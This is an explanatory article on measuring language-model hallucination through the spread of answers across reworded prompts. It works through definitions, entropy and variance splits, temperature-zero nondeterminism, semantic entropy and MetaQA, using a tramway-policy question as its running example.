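# Using the spread of a language model's answers across reworded prompts to measure hallucination on open-ended tasks

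## What does it mean for a model to hallucinate when there is no single right answer?

Researchers say a large language model hallucinates when it produces false statements that read as smoothly as the rest of its text. When a question has a known answer, they can measure hallucination by comparing the model's answers with an answer key. Policy recommendations, book reviews and advice have no answer key, so some evaluators give the model the same request in several wordings, collect many answers, and treat the amount of disagreement among them as a sign of hallucination.

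Whether disagreement among answers is a sign of hallucination depends on what causes the disagreement and on what "hallucination" means. Researchers use the word in at least four ways.

### How one prompt yields many answers

A prompt is the text a user gives a model. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A decoding rule picks one, the program appends it, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text.

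The example from here on will be the question "Should a town of 50,000 people replace car lanes on its main street with a tramway?" Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 as the first token, "No" 0.3, and "It" (as in "It depends") 0.1. If the first token is drawn at random with these probabilities, about 60 in 100 answers will start with "Yes". Every later token depends on the first, so that one draw can change the whole answer.

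Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the three numbers above become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Nucleus sampling, another common setting, restricts the draw to the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, such as 0.95. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) names both as ways to get varied responses from the same prompt.

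Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, consider it essential when comparing wordings because it removes sampling noise, so if two paraphrases still get different answers, the difference must come from the paraphrase. But greedy decoding can also make a model look more consistent on a single prompt than it is. In the example, it starts with "Yes" every time, even though other tokens had 40% of the probability. It can also exaggerate the difference between two prompts. If a paraphrase shifts the probabilities to 0.45 for "Yes" and 0.48 for "No", the greedy answer flips, although the probability of "Yes" fell by only fifteen points.

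So it is better to think of a prompt as having an answer distribution, meaning the set of answers the model can give and how often it gives each. Spread is how much the answers in a collection differ, by some stated measure. Within-prompt spread is the spread of answers to one fixed prompt. Between-prompt spread is the difference that remains between the answer distributions of different wordings after accounting for within-prompt spread. A rewording here is any change meant to keep the meaning, such as a paraphrase or a new order of options.

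Within-prompt spread can matter a good deal even for a plain factual question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a model asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?" (Sotorasib is a cancer drug). Under identical instructions, it sometimes names the right variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. A tester who asked only once would judge the model correct or hallucinating depending on which answer it happened to give.

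### A verdict and its reasons

Open-ended and subjective tasks both lack an answer key, and people tend to lump them together. An open-ended task asks for free text and has many acceptable answers. "Explain how tramways get their power" is open-ended, though nearly everything in a good answer is a matter of fact. A subjective task asks for a judgement, preference or opinion on which informed people may differ, and it needn't be open-ended. For example, "Tram or bus? Answer in one word" is subjective but allows only two answers.

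A typical answer to the tramway question contains both a verdict ("Yes, it should") and reasons for it. The verdict is a judgement, so a transport planner and a shopkeeper could read the same evidence and disagree about it without either being wrong. But the reasons may include checkable claims, meaning statements that evidence can show to be true or false, such as "A 2019 study of forty French towns found that retail sales rose by 22% after the tram opened." If no such study exists, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this factual fabrication, as opposed to factual contradiction, where a model gets an existing fact wrong.

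Even when a task has no single right answer, many of the sentences in a response to it can be plainly right or wrong, which partly answers the question of what hallucination means for such tasks.

### Four definitions of hallucination

Older definitions compare the model's output with a text it was given. Under these definitions, a summary contains a hallucination if it includes material that the source document doesn't support, even if that material is true. Later work also compares the output with facts about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two approaches conflict. A prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher would call this a hallucination because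 it contradicts the source, but a researcher who works on general question answering would consider it true.

Liu and colleagues propose to settle such cases by having evaluators state their assumptions: a reference world (a document, a database, the facts of real life), which part of it the model can see, and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim in the answer is then true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In the tramway example, if the reference world is the published research record, the claim about the 2019 study is false. But nothing in that record could make "Yes, it should" false, so an answer that gives only a verdict can't be a hallucination under this definition, however often the verdict changes.

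Some claims fall in between because they are too vague to refute, such as "Towns like this usually see trade pick up within two years." Liu and colleagues would label a claim unknown if nobody can evaluate it, and would not count it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* classifies entirely unverifiable claims, and overgeneralized ones, as fabrication. This choice could change the hallucination rate a lot on open-ended tasks, where vague claims are common.

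In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination more strictly, as a confident incorrect response. By "confident" they mean only that the text doesn't explicitly express uncertainty. They argue that current models are always fluent, so fluency no longer helps to tell responses apart, whereas an error stated without hedging gives the reader no cue to check it. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, has a compatible rule, under which annotators mark a cautious answer as no hallucination. Confidence in this sense is judged one answer at a time, so a model can give ten incompatible answers, and thus show a wide spread, without expressing uncertainty in any of them.

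Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, all on text and from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 40% used the word for any factual error, 35% for confident or plausible errors, 21% for unfaithfulness to a supplied text, and 4% for inconsistency within a single response.

Flouro and Chadwick reserve the word "hallucination" for something none of those categories covers, which is when a model gives divergent answers to prompts with the same meaning. They class an answer that is wrong but stable as bias or missing knowledge, and confident guessing as a failure of calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy). Their motive is sensible, since someone who rephrases a question and gets a different answer has reason to distrust the model whichever answer was right, and can notice the difference without an answer key.

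The idea also has a history in machine translation. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) traces it to Lee and colleagues, who in 2018 defined hallucination as a vastly different, inadequate output after a small disturbance of the input. Raunak and colleagues tested for this by putting one common token in front of a German sentence and checking whether the new English translation had almost no overlap with the earlier one. This happened at least once for 51 of the 100 training sentences that their small model had memorized most strongly, compared with 1 of 100 random ones.

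But two features of that test don't carry over to a question about tramways. The test used only sentences that the model had already translated at least passably, and judging that required a reference translation, which is an answer key. The source sentence also fixes what the output should mean, so a drastic change had to be a fault. Raunak and colleagues kept a separate category of "natural" hallucinations, which occur without any disturbance. In one, a German sentence about the intensity of inspections came out as "blood alone moves the wheel of history". *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) keeps this division and describes the disturbance test as a check of robustness to things like misspellings.

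The tramway question comes with no document, so departure from supplied text drops out. The other three definitions sort some possible answers as follows.

| What the model does | False about the world | Confident incorrectness | Instability under rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the same invented study under every wording, without hedging | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cites an invented study under one wording only, without hedging | Yes | Yes | Yes |
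| Changes its verdict with the wording, and every stated fact is true | No | No | Yes |
| Writes "I'm not sure, but I think a study found…" under every wording, and the study is invented | Disputed | No | No |

The first and third rows show the problem with defining hallucination as instability. Under that definition, spread measures hallucination by definition, and there is nothing left to test. But a model that repeats the same fabrication every time doesn't count as hallucinating, while one that wavers on a finely balanced question does, even if it has written nothing false. (Flouro and Chadwick ran their tests on arithmetic and factual recall, where wavering leads to a mistake at least half the time; the third row extends their definition to opinions.) Under the other definitions, spread is at most a symptom of hallucination, and experiments are needed to find out how reliable a symptom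 it is.

From here on, hallucination means false or unsupported content presented as fact. This definition doesn't depend on spread, so evidence could refute the claim that spread indicates hallucination.

### Two uses of "confabulation"

The literature also uses the term "confabulation", which is easy to misread. Farquhar and colleagues use it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts the random draws). They illustrate this with the Sotorasib answers. They explicitly exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong because it learned a common misconception.

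Kim and colleagues use the same word, "confabulation", for a wrong answer that no paraphrase, instruction or decoding setting corrects. The term comes from clinical practice, where it describes a patient who fills a gap in memory with a false story, and they suppose that the model likewise lacks the fact or can't retrieve it. If some rewording does bring out the correct answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after the people who reply "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah. By this definition a wrong Sotorasib answer is a semantic illusion, because the model gives the right one on another draw. The two papers use the word differently even though Yarin Gal is an author of both.

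Farquhar and colleagues' usage is still current. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, applies the word to answers that conflict across repeated generations. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, prefer "randomness", partly to avoid claims about what a model knows.

It seems best to follow them and drop the word. Below, a persistent error is a wrong answer that remains wrong under every rewording tried, and a wording-dependent error is one that becomes right under at least one. Kim and colleagues point out that testing more wordings can reveal that a seemingly persistent error was wording-dependent, but never the reverse. The wrong answers in a persistent error can also vary. If a model dates the opening of an obscure tramway to 1887, then 1902, then 1911, all wrongly, it makes a persistent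 error with a large spread, which would be a confabulation in both senses.

### Why anyone expects a grounded answer to survive rewording

The intuition behind the method is that when a model's training text strongly supports one answer, the model puts most of its probability on that answer, so sampling again or rewording the prompt should not change the response. When the training text supports no particular answer, the probability is spread over many plausible continuations, and small changes select different ones. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that an uncertain model generates arbitrary answers, so checking whether several samples mean the same thing can reveal its uncertainty.

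Comparing answers across reworded prompts works quite convincingly for the invented tramway study. If the question is asked in ten wordings, all ten answers will probably say that trams run on rails, while the 2019 study of forty French towns may become a 2016 report on a dozen German ones. The method is less convincing for a myth that thousands of web pages repeat, because the myth is false but grounded in the training text, so it may appear in every answer. The model's verdict could also change between wordings simply because the considerations are close to balanced, even if it fabricated nothing.

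The method has no single founding paper and draws on three lines of work with different aims. One is consistency-based hallucination detection. Its best-known example, SelfCheckGPT (2023), samples several outputs and looks for contradictions. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the premise as being that generations backed by knowledge agree with each other more. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025) notes that such resampling has an advantage over methods that read a model's internals, because it needs no access to them. Another line, the study of prompt sensitivity, varies the prompt itself, often in trivial ways such as changing the order of multiple-choice options. Ganesh and colleagues connect prompt sensitivity to hallucination, but they deliberately stay with multiple choice because free text would require a further component, usually another model,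 to judge the answers, and that judge has reliability problems of its own.

The remaining line of research tests whether models hold stable opinions by asking them questions of value or policy in varied forms. It comes closest to the tramway verdict, and it has never had an answer key. If a model's answer changes, that is evidence that it has no settled opinion on the matter, which is a different finding from hallucination.

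## How is the spread of answers turned into a number?

Most published methods measure the disagreement among a model's answers in similar steps. The evaluator collects answers to each wording of the prompt, records them in a form that a program can compare, and computes how much they differ within each wording and between wordings.

### Collecting and recording the answers

The tramway question could be reworded as "Is it a good idea for a town of 50,000 to give up car lanes on its main street for a tramway?" Ten answers to each of the two wordings make a grid of twenty. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a grid by the number of wordings and the number of answers per wording. The same total of twelve answers could come from two wordings with six answers each, or from six wordings with two each.

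Collecting one answer per wording takes fewer model runs, but the evaluator can't separate the spread due to wording from the spread due to sampling. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested models on benchmark questions altered by typos, paraphrases and similar changes. They ran each version once, so some of the variation they measured may come from sampling, and they call their estimate of the variation due to wording an upper bound.

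The wordings must also be versions of the same request. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) formally assumes that all variants keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring. Adding "Answer in one word" to one variant of the tramway question would violate this assumption because it changes the answer format.

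Then the evaluator decides what to record about each answer. If the prompt asks for a rating, such as support for the tramway from 1 to 10, the evaluator can record that number. If the answer is free text, a person or a program can record whether it is for or against the tramway. Semantic clustering keeps more of the content by grouping answers that mean the same thing, so "Yes, build it" and "The town should go ahead" fall into one cluster, and each cluster becomes a category. An embedding model can also convert each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a position in space. Texts with similar meanings should end up near each other.

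### Entropy and distance

Shannon entropy is the usual measure of spread for categories. If p(a) is the share of answers in category a, then

H(p) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where the sum runs over all categories. Entropy is zero when every answer falls into the same category. An even split between two categories gives 1 bit, a split of 8 to 2 gives 0.72 bits, and K equally common categories give log₂ K bits. Semantic entropy is this formula applied to semantic clusters. Some papers, including that of Cox and colleagues, use natural logarithms, which make every value about 0.69 times as large, so figures from different papers may need converting.

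Total variation distance compares two answer distributions, p and q:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|.

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. Suppose one wording of the tramway question gives 8 answers for and 2 against, and the other gives 2 for and 8 against. The distance is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6, so six of the ten answers to one wording would have to switch sides for the distributions to match.

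For embeddings, an evaluator can average the distance between pairs of answers. When both answers in each pair come from the same wording, this mean embedding distance measures within-prompt spread. When they come from different wordings, it contains both kinds of spread, and will be above zero even if the wording has no effect. To isolate the effect of wording, the evaluator has to compare it with the average for pairs from the same wording. Cox and colleagues use a close relative, the variance of the vectors around their center, added up over all dimensions. (The average squared distance between two randomly drawn answers is exactly twice this variance.)

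Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) combined semantic clustering with total variation distance in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They had trained models to add hedges such as "it is likely that" to their answers, and wanted to know whether the training had also changed the content. For each factual question, they drew 20 answers from OLMo2 13B, a fairly small open model, under each of two conditions, and pooled the 40 answers. A second language model compared each answer in turn with one randomly chosen member of every existing cluster, ignoring hedges. If it found a match, the answer joined that cluster. Otherwise, the answer started a new one. The share of each condition's answers in each cluster gave two distributions, and the researchers computed the total variation distance between them.

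The researchers compared the original model's answers with those of its trained versions, and its answers to a plain prompt with its answers to a prompt that asked for hedging. As a baseline, they compared two batches of answers to the same plain prompt, because two batches of 20 will usually differ a little by chance. Training changed the distribution of answers only slightly more than this baseline difference, and one version of the training changed it less than asking for hedging did.

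To check the clustering, Eikema and colleagues sorted the answers to ten questions by hand. The Rand index, which is the share of answer pairs that are together in both sortings or apart in both, averaged 0.960. But when a question has many small clusters, most pairs are apart in almost any sorting, so a high Rand index is easy to get. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, and it averaged only 0.476. Eikema and colleagues take the results as support for their procedure, but the adjusted figure suggests that the judge and the human often grouped answers differently. This probably affects their comparisons less than it would affect an entropy reported by itself, since the baseline has clustering errors too.

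### Agreement across wordings

Other measures use one answer per wording and are based on how often those answers agree. For example, an evaluator might ask a model the tramway question in ten wordings and get seven answers for and three against.

Flouro and Chadwick's measure, Paraphrase Consistency or PC@k, is the share of the commonest answer among k wordings:

PC@k = (number of wordings that give the commonest answer) / k.

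The score here is 0.7. Flouro and Chadwick call the average score over all questions in a dataset its semantic stability. The lowest possible score depends on the number of categories. For a yes-or-no verdict it is 0.5, which means maximal disagreement, but the same score would mean moderate agreement on a question with many possible answers.

Ganesh and colleagues define self-consistency as the chance that two randomly chosen wordings give the same answer. If the same wording can be drawn twice, this is the sum of the squared shares of each answer, so a 70/30 split gives 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. They count a question as insensitive to the prompt if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. With ten wordings and two possible answers, a question still qualifies if one wording gives a different answer from the rest (0.82), but not if two do (0.68).

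Ambiguity describes a whole set of questions. It is the share of questions on which at least two wordings give different answers:

ambiguity = (number of questions whose answer ever changes) / (number of questions).

A question with a 7/3 split counts as much as one with a 9/1 split. Adding wordings can raise ambiguity but never lower it, because a single differing answer is enough for a question to count. So ambiguity measured with five wordings isn't comparable with ambiguity measured with fifty.

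None of these measures separates within-prompt from between-prompt spread. Flouro and Chadwick use greedy decoding to remove within-prompt spread. Ganesh and colleagues select the multiple-choice option with the highest length-adjusted probability under the model, so neither procedure involves random sampling.

### Splitting the entropy

When each wording has several answers, an evaluator can split the total spread exactly into a within-prompt part and a between-prompt part.

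Call the answer distributions of n wordings p₁, …, pₙ, and let p̄ be their average. If every wording has the same number of answers, p̄ is also the distribution of all the answers pooled together. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. For wording i and the pool it is

D(pᵢ ‖ p̄) = Σ pᵢ(a) log₂ [pᵢ(a) / p̄(a)].

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JSD, is the average of these n values. For two distributions it can't exceed log 2, as *Beyond Entropy* (2026) notes, which is 1 bit. To see how it relates to entropy, write the logarithm of the ratio as a difference:

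JSD = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) log₂ pᵢ(a) − (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) log₂ p̄(a).

The part that contains log₂ pᵢ(a) is the average entropy of the individual wordings with a minus sign in front. In the other part, log₂ p̄(a) is the same for every wording, so averaging over wordings simply replaces pᵢ(a) with p̄(a). Together with its minus sign, that part is the entropy of the pool. Therefore JSD = H(p̄) − (average of H(pᵢ)), or

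H(p̄) = average of H(pᵢ) + JSD.

The entropy of the pooled answers equals the mean within-prompt entropy plus the divergence between wordings. Cox and colleagues use an equivalent formula and call the two parts sampling uncertainty and paraphrase uncertainty. They also call them "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty, which can mislead because their "epistemic" part covers only the effect of paraphrasing, not everything a model might fail to know.

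The tramway example shows how the split works. Each wording has ten answers, coded as for or against.

| Wording A (for/against) | Wording B (for/against) | Pooled entropy | Within wordings | Between wordings | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 5/5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| 10/0 | 0/10 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 8/2 | 2/8 | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.6 |
| 10/0 | 10/0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

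Each of the top three rows has ten answers for and ten against in total, so an evaluator who pooled the answers across wordings would get 1 bit for all three. But a model with splits of 5/5 and 5/5 gives each verdict about equally often under either wording, while one with splits of 10/0 and 0/10 completely reverses its verdict when the wording changes.

Every measure is zero in the bottom row, and would still be zero if all twenty answers cited the same invented study of forty French towns, because the formulas use only how often each category occurs, not whether the answers are true.

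### Splitting the variance of ratings

Entropy treats ratings of 7 and 8 as no more alike than ratings of 1 and 9. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, accounts for how far apart the ratings are, and it can be split into parts much as entropy can.

Let yᵢⱼ be rating j under wording i, ȳᵢ the mean for that wording, and ȳ the mean of all ratings. Each rating's distance from the overall mean consists of two steps:

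yᵢⱼ − ȳ = (yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ) + (ȳᵢ − ȳ).

Square both sides and average over all the ratings. Squaring also produces a cross term, 2(yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)(ȳᵢ − ȳ), but it averages to zero, because the ratings under any one wording lie as far above their own mean in total as below it. With equal numbers of ratings per wording, this leaves

total variance = mean of the within-prompt variances + variance of the wording means.

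Suppose wording A produces ratings of 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, and wording B produces 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Each set has a variance of 0.4. The means are 7 and 4, each 1.5 away from the overall mean of 5.5, so the variance of the means is 2.25. Adding the two gives a total variance of 2.65, 85% of which comes from the difference between wordings.

Cox and colleagues apply the same rule to embeddings by splitting the variance in each dimension and adding up the results. They then divide the between-prompt variance by the total. On trivia questions with two paraphrases and six answers to each, this ratio was 38% for Llama 2-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. They compare this with the roughly 17% that chance alone would produce if the wording made no difference.

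The variance of the means can miss a real change, though. If wording A always gets a 5 and wording B gets 1 half the time and 9 the other half, both means are 5 and the between-prompt variance is zero, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of ratings is 1 bit, the maximum. The two methods also give somewhat different results on simple verdicts. With "for" coded as 1 and "against" as 0, the splits of 8/2 and 2/8 have a within-prompt variance of 0.16 and a between-prompt variance of 0.09, so 36% of the spread is between wordings by variance, compared with 28% by entropy.

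Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, added standard deviations (the square roots of variances) instead of variances. They put ten items from international values surveys to twelve models, including GPT-4o and several small open ones, and calculated one standard deviation over ten random seeds with a fixed prompt and another over 30 prompt variants. Adding the two overstates the total spread. In the ratings example, the standard deviations are 0.63 and 1.5, which sum to 2.13, but the standard deviation of all ten ratings is 1.63. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge this and use the sum as a deliberately cautious upper bound on noise.

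Perhaps more importantly, they ran the open models at temperature 1 to measure the effect of the seed and at temperature 0 to measure that of the prompt, so the two figures describe different answer distributions and aren't parts of one total. Their prompt variants also changed the tone from neutral to friendly or combative, which goes beyond paraphrase.

### The same answers, recorded differently

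An evaluator can measure very different levels of agreement in the same answers depending on whether they compare the chosen options or the exact text. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024, current version April 2025), Atil, Aykent and colleagues gave five models the same multiple-choice questions ten times each. On a task that involved picking the humorous alteration of a band or film name, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on 95.2% of the questions, but it did not produce identical text in all ten runs on any question.

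Differences in format can also inflate a measure of instability meant to compare content. Flouro and Chadwick report that their uncompressed model gave answers to arithmetic problems in different formats. If "42" and "The answer is 42" count as different answers, part of the disagreement that PC@k measures on these problems comes from formatting.

At the other extreme, Romanou and colleagues code each answer only as correct or incorrect. They split the variance by question rather than by wording to separate the difficulty of the questions from the effect of altering them, and the coding suits that purpose. But if a model gives one wrong answer under the original wording and a different wrong answer after a typo, both are coded as incorrect, so the change adds nothing to the measured spread. The method also requires an answer key, so it couldn't apply to a verdict on tramways.

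On open-ended tasks, the choice of measure can change whether the prompt or repeated sampling accounts for more of the spread. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for uses for a plastic bottle. They collected 100 responses from each model to each of ten prompts. When an automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas, the choice of prompt accounted for 36.43% of the variance, and repeated sampling from the same model and prompt accounted for 10.56%. When they instead counted the ideas in each of the same responses, the prompt accounted for 4.22% and repeated sampling for 33.70%.

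So whether the prompt mattered more than chance depends on what is scored. Two features of the design probably raise the prompt's share of the variation in originality scores. Several prompts gave new instructions, such as to adopt a creative persona, and only four were minor variations, such as a paraphrase or added typos. Each response's originality score was also the mean over all its ideas, nearly 50 on average, and a mean fluctuates less from one response to the next than the score of a single idea would.

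The spread measured by semantic clustering depends on how much of two answers must match for them to share a cluster. Suppose all twenty tramway answers are in favor, but each cites a different invented study. Coded by verdict, they have no spread, but a judge that compares whole answers might put each one in its own cluster. The pooled entropy is then log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, of which 3.32 lie within wordings and 1 lies between them. That is the highest between-prompt value possible for two wordings, and the total variation distance is also at its maximum of 1, even though the wording may have had no influence. Two batches of ten answers to a single wording would give the same result, so a same-prompt baseline like Eikema and colleagues' would reveal the problem. The answers in their study were easier to cluster, since at least 98% of them made only one assertion.

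Clustering also counts two answers as either the same or different, even when they partly agree. In their instructions to the judge, Eikema and colleagues use "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" as an example of different answers to the question of where Barack Obama was born. A model that alternates between these has the same semantic entropy as one that alternates between Honolulu and Chicago. Cox and colleagues object to entropy because sorting answers into separate classes discards this partial similarity, and they propose embedding variance instead.

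However, a general-purpose embedding model may place answers with opposite verdicts close together, such as "The town should build the tramway" and "The town should not build the tramway", because they share a topic and nearly all their words. Cox and colleagues' experiments don't show how serious this problem is, since they used vectors derived from a graph of relations between answers, such as whether one entails another, and tested them on trivia questions with short answers.

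### Variation at temperature zero

Atil and colleagues set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed, so their ten runs should have given identical outputs. Instead, even the chosen answers differed. GPT-4o picked the same option in all ten runs on only half of the college mathematics questions, Llama-3-70B on a quarter, and Mixtral-8x7B on 7%. Across all tasks, agreement was lower for longer outputs, which is a bad sign for open-ended tasks, where answers tend to be long. These are older models, but the cause of the differences isn't specific to them.

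Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of addition. This usually has no visible effect, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when the two most likely tokens are almost tied, the tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token may then differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his website, explains that batch size varies with server load. Users can't control that load. Consistent with this explanation, Atil and colleagues got identical results from Llama-3-8B when they ran it on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations.

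*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) isolates the effect of batching by running one fixed prompt through Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output differed from that of the prompt run alone, starting at the 58th token. The output did not change in batches of 32 or 128 identical prompts, or in a batch of 128 mixed prompts. This shows that batching can change the output, but not how often it does.

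These findings weaken the case for using greedy decoding to isolate the effect of wording. If a greedy answer can change when the prompt stays the same, a difference between two paraphrases may come from the server rather than the wording. The problem is probably worst for close verdicts, where near-ties between tokens are likely. An evaluator can check for this by sending each wording several times, even at temperature zero, and then splitting the spread as before.

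*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, includes reasoning models that can't be run at a temperature of zero, only at their default setting, so nobody can compute PC@k for them as Flouro and Chadwick define it. Where the temperature is adjustable, it has a large effect on the measured spread. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which repeatedly asks models to choose travel destinations, entropy rose with temperature in all six combinations of departure airport and traveler. Within-prompt entropy measured at temperature 0.2 therefore can't serve as a baseline for entropy measured at 1.0, even for the same model and question.

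## Which methods reword the prompt to detect hallucination in free text?

Few published methods reword a prompt, collect free-text answers and measure how much those answers differ. Semantic entropy, the starting point for most later work, resamples answers to a fixed prompt. MetaQA rewrites the model's answer. Semantic Divergence Metrics (SDM) do reword the prompt, but the SDM score measures how far the answers are from the prompts, not from one another.

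### Semantic entropy

To compute semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1 and used GPT-3.5 to determine which ones entail one another. They also sampled one answer at temperature 0.1, treated it as the model's best answer, and checked its accuracy.

Two answers share a cluster if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" implies nothing by itself, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." The program sorts the answers into clusters one by one, much as Eikema and colleagues later did. If the evaluator can see token probabilities, a cluster's weight comes from the probabilities of its answers, adjusted for length. Otherwise, its weight is its share of the answers. The score is the entropy of these weights.

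Mutual entailment is a strict test. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". Both answers were correct, but the year doesn't imply the full date, so they fell into two clusters and the entropy rose.

On short factual questions, semantic entropy separates wrong answers from right ones fairly well. Across several open models from 2023, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.79, where chance is 0.5).

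Later papers use the name "semantic entropy" loosely. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses it for a score computed by converting answers to embeddings and grouping those with a cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) above 0.75. This method doesn't test for entailment, so contradictory answers could end up in the same cluster. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes other variants, such as Kernel Language Entropy, that replace separate clusters with degrees of similarity. These should help with cases like the BSkyB date, but they still keep the prompt fixed.

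### Asking new questions about each claim

Clustering whole answers works poorly for long texts, because two paragraphs seldom agree on everything. Farquhar and colleagues developed a separate procedure for these, and tested it on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. They couldn't just resample each sentence, since one draw might describe the person's family and the next their profession. Instead, they worked claim by claim:

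1. A language model splits the biography into factual claims.
2. It writes six questions to which each claim could be the answer.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. It also sees the text that came before the claim.
4. The program computes the semantic entropy of the three new answers plus the original claim, then averages over the six questions.

Suppose an answer about the tramway includes the claim that retail sales in French towns rose by 22%, and one of the questions is "By how much did retail sales rise?" If the new answers are 22%, 15% and 30%, they and the original claim form clusters of two, one and one, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. Including the original claim makes a difference when the new answers agree with one another but not with it. Three answers of 15% have zero entropy by themselves, but 0.81 bits together with the original 22%.

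GPT-4 gets several questions about the same claim, which resembles rewording. But the program computes entropy for each question separately and then averages the results, so it never directly compares answers to different questions. Farquhar and colleagues mention rephrasing the input only as a possible extension.

Hand labelling marked 45 of the 150 claims as false. Semantic entropy identified these better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. The main source of errors was the questions, which sometimes missed obvious aspects of a claim. An earlier fabrication may also steer all three new answers toward the same false claim, because GPT-4 sees the preceding text.

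The procedure still suits open-ended tasks better than the other methods described here, because it scores checkable claims separately. On the tramway question, it would score the invented French study and, if it splits the text into factual claims as intended, ignore the verdict.

### MetaQA rewrites the answer

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaQA, which transforms the model's answer and leaves the question unchanged. *Prompt-Response Semantic Divergence Metrics for Faithfulness Hallucination and Misalignment Detection* (Halperin, 2025) incorrectly describes MetaQA as paraphrasing the prompt and comparing the new answer with the original one.

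The model first gives a short answer, then writes several paraphrases of it and several negations. In separate requests, the same model judges whether each statement is true, replying "Yes", "No" or "Not sure". If the original answer is right, the model should accept the paraphrases and reject the negations. Each "Yes" or "No" that breaks this pattern scores 1, each "Not sure" scores 0.5, and the average over all replies is the hallucination score. Yang and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if its score is at least 0.5.

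For the invented study, a paraphrase might be "Retail sales in forty French towns went up by 22% after their trams opened, according to research from 2019." The model might cite this study every time someone asks about tramways and still reject the paraphrase, because judging a statement is a different task from producing one. In an example from Yang and colleagues, ChatGPT repeated a false legal answer in most samples. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between samples, gave the answer a hallucination score of only 0.1. MetaQA gave it 1.0 because the model didn't confirm any of the rewritten statements.

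Yang and colleagues tested both methods on 1,582 questions with known answers, from three datasets that cover common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning, and facts that change over time or rest on false premises. For GPT-4o, MetaQA had an average precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.50, compared with 0.63 and 0.31 for SelfCheckGPT. So about three in ten of the answers MetaQA flagged were correct, and it missed half of the hallucinations. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, MetaQA had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.435, compared with 0.205 for SelfCheckGPT.

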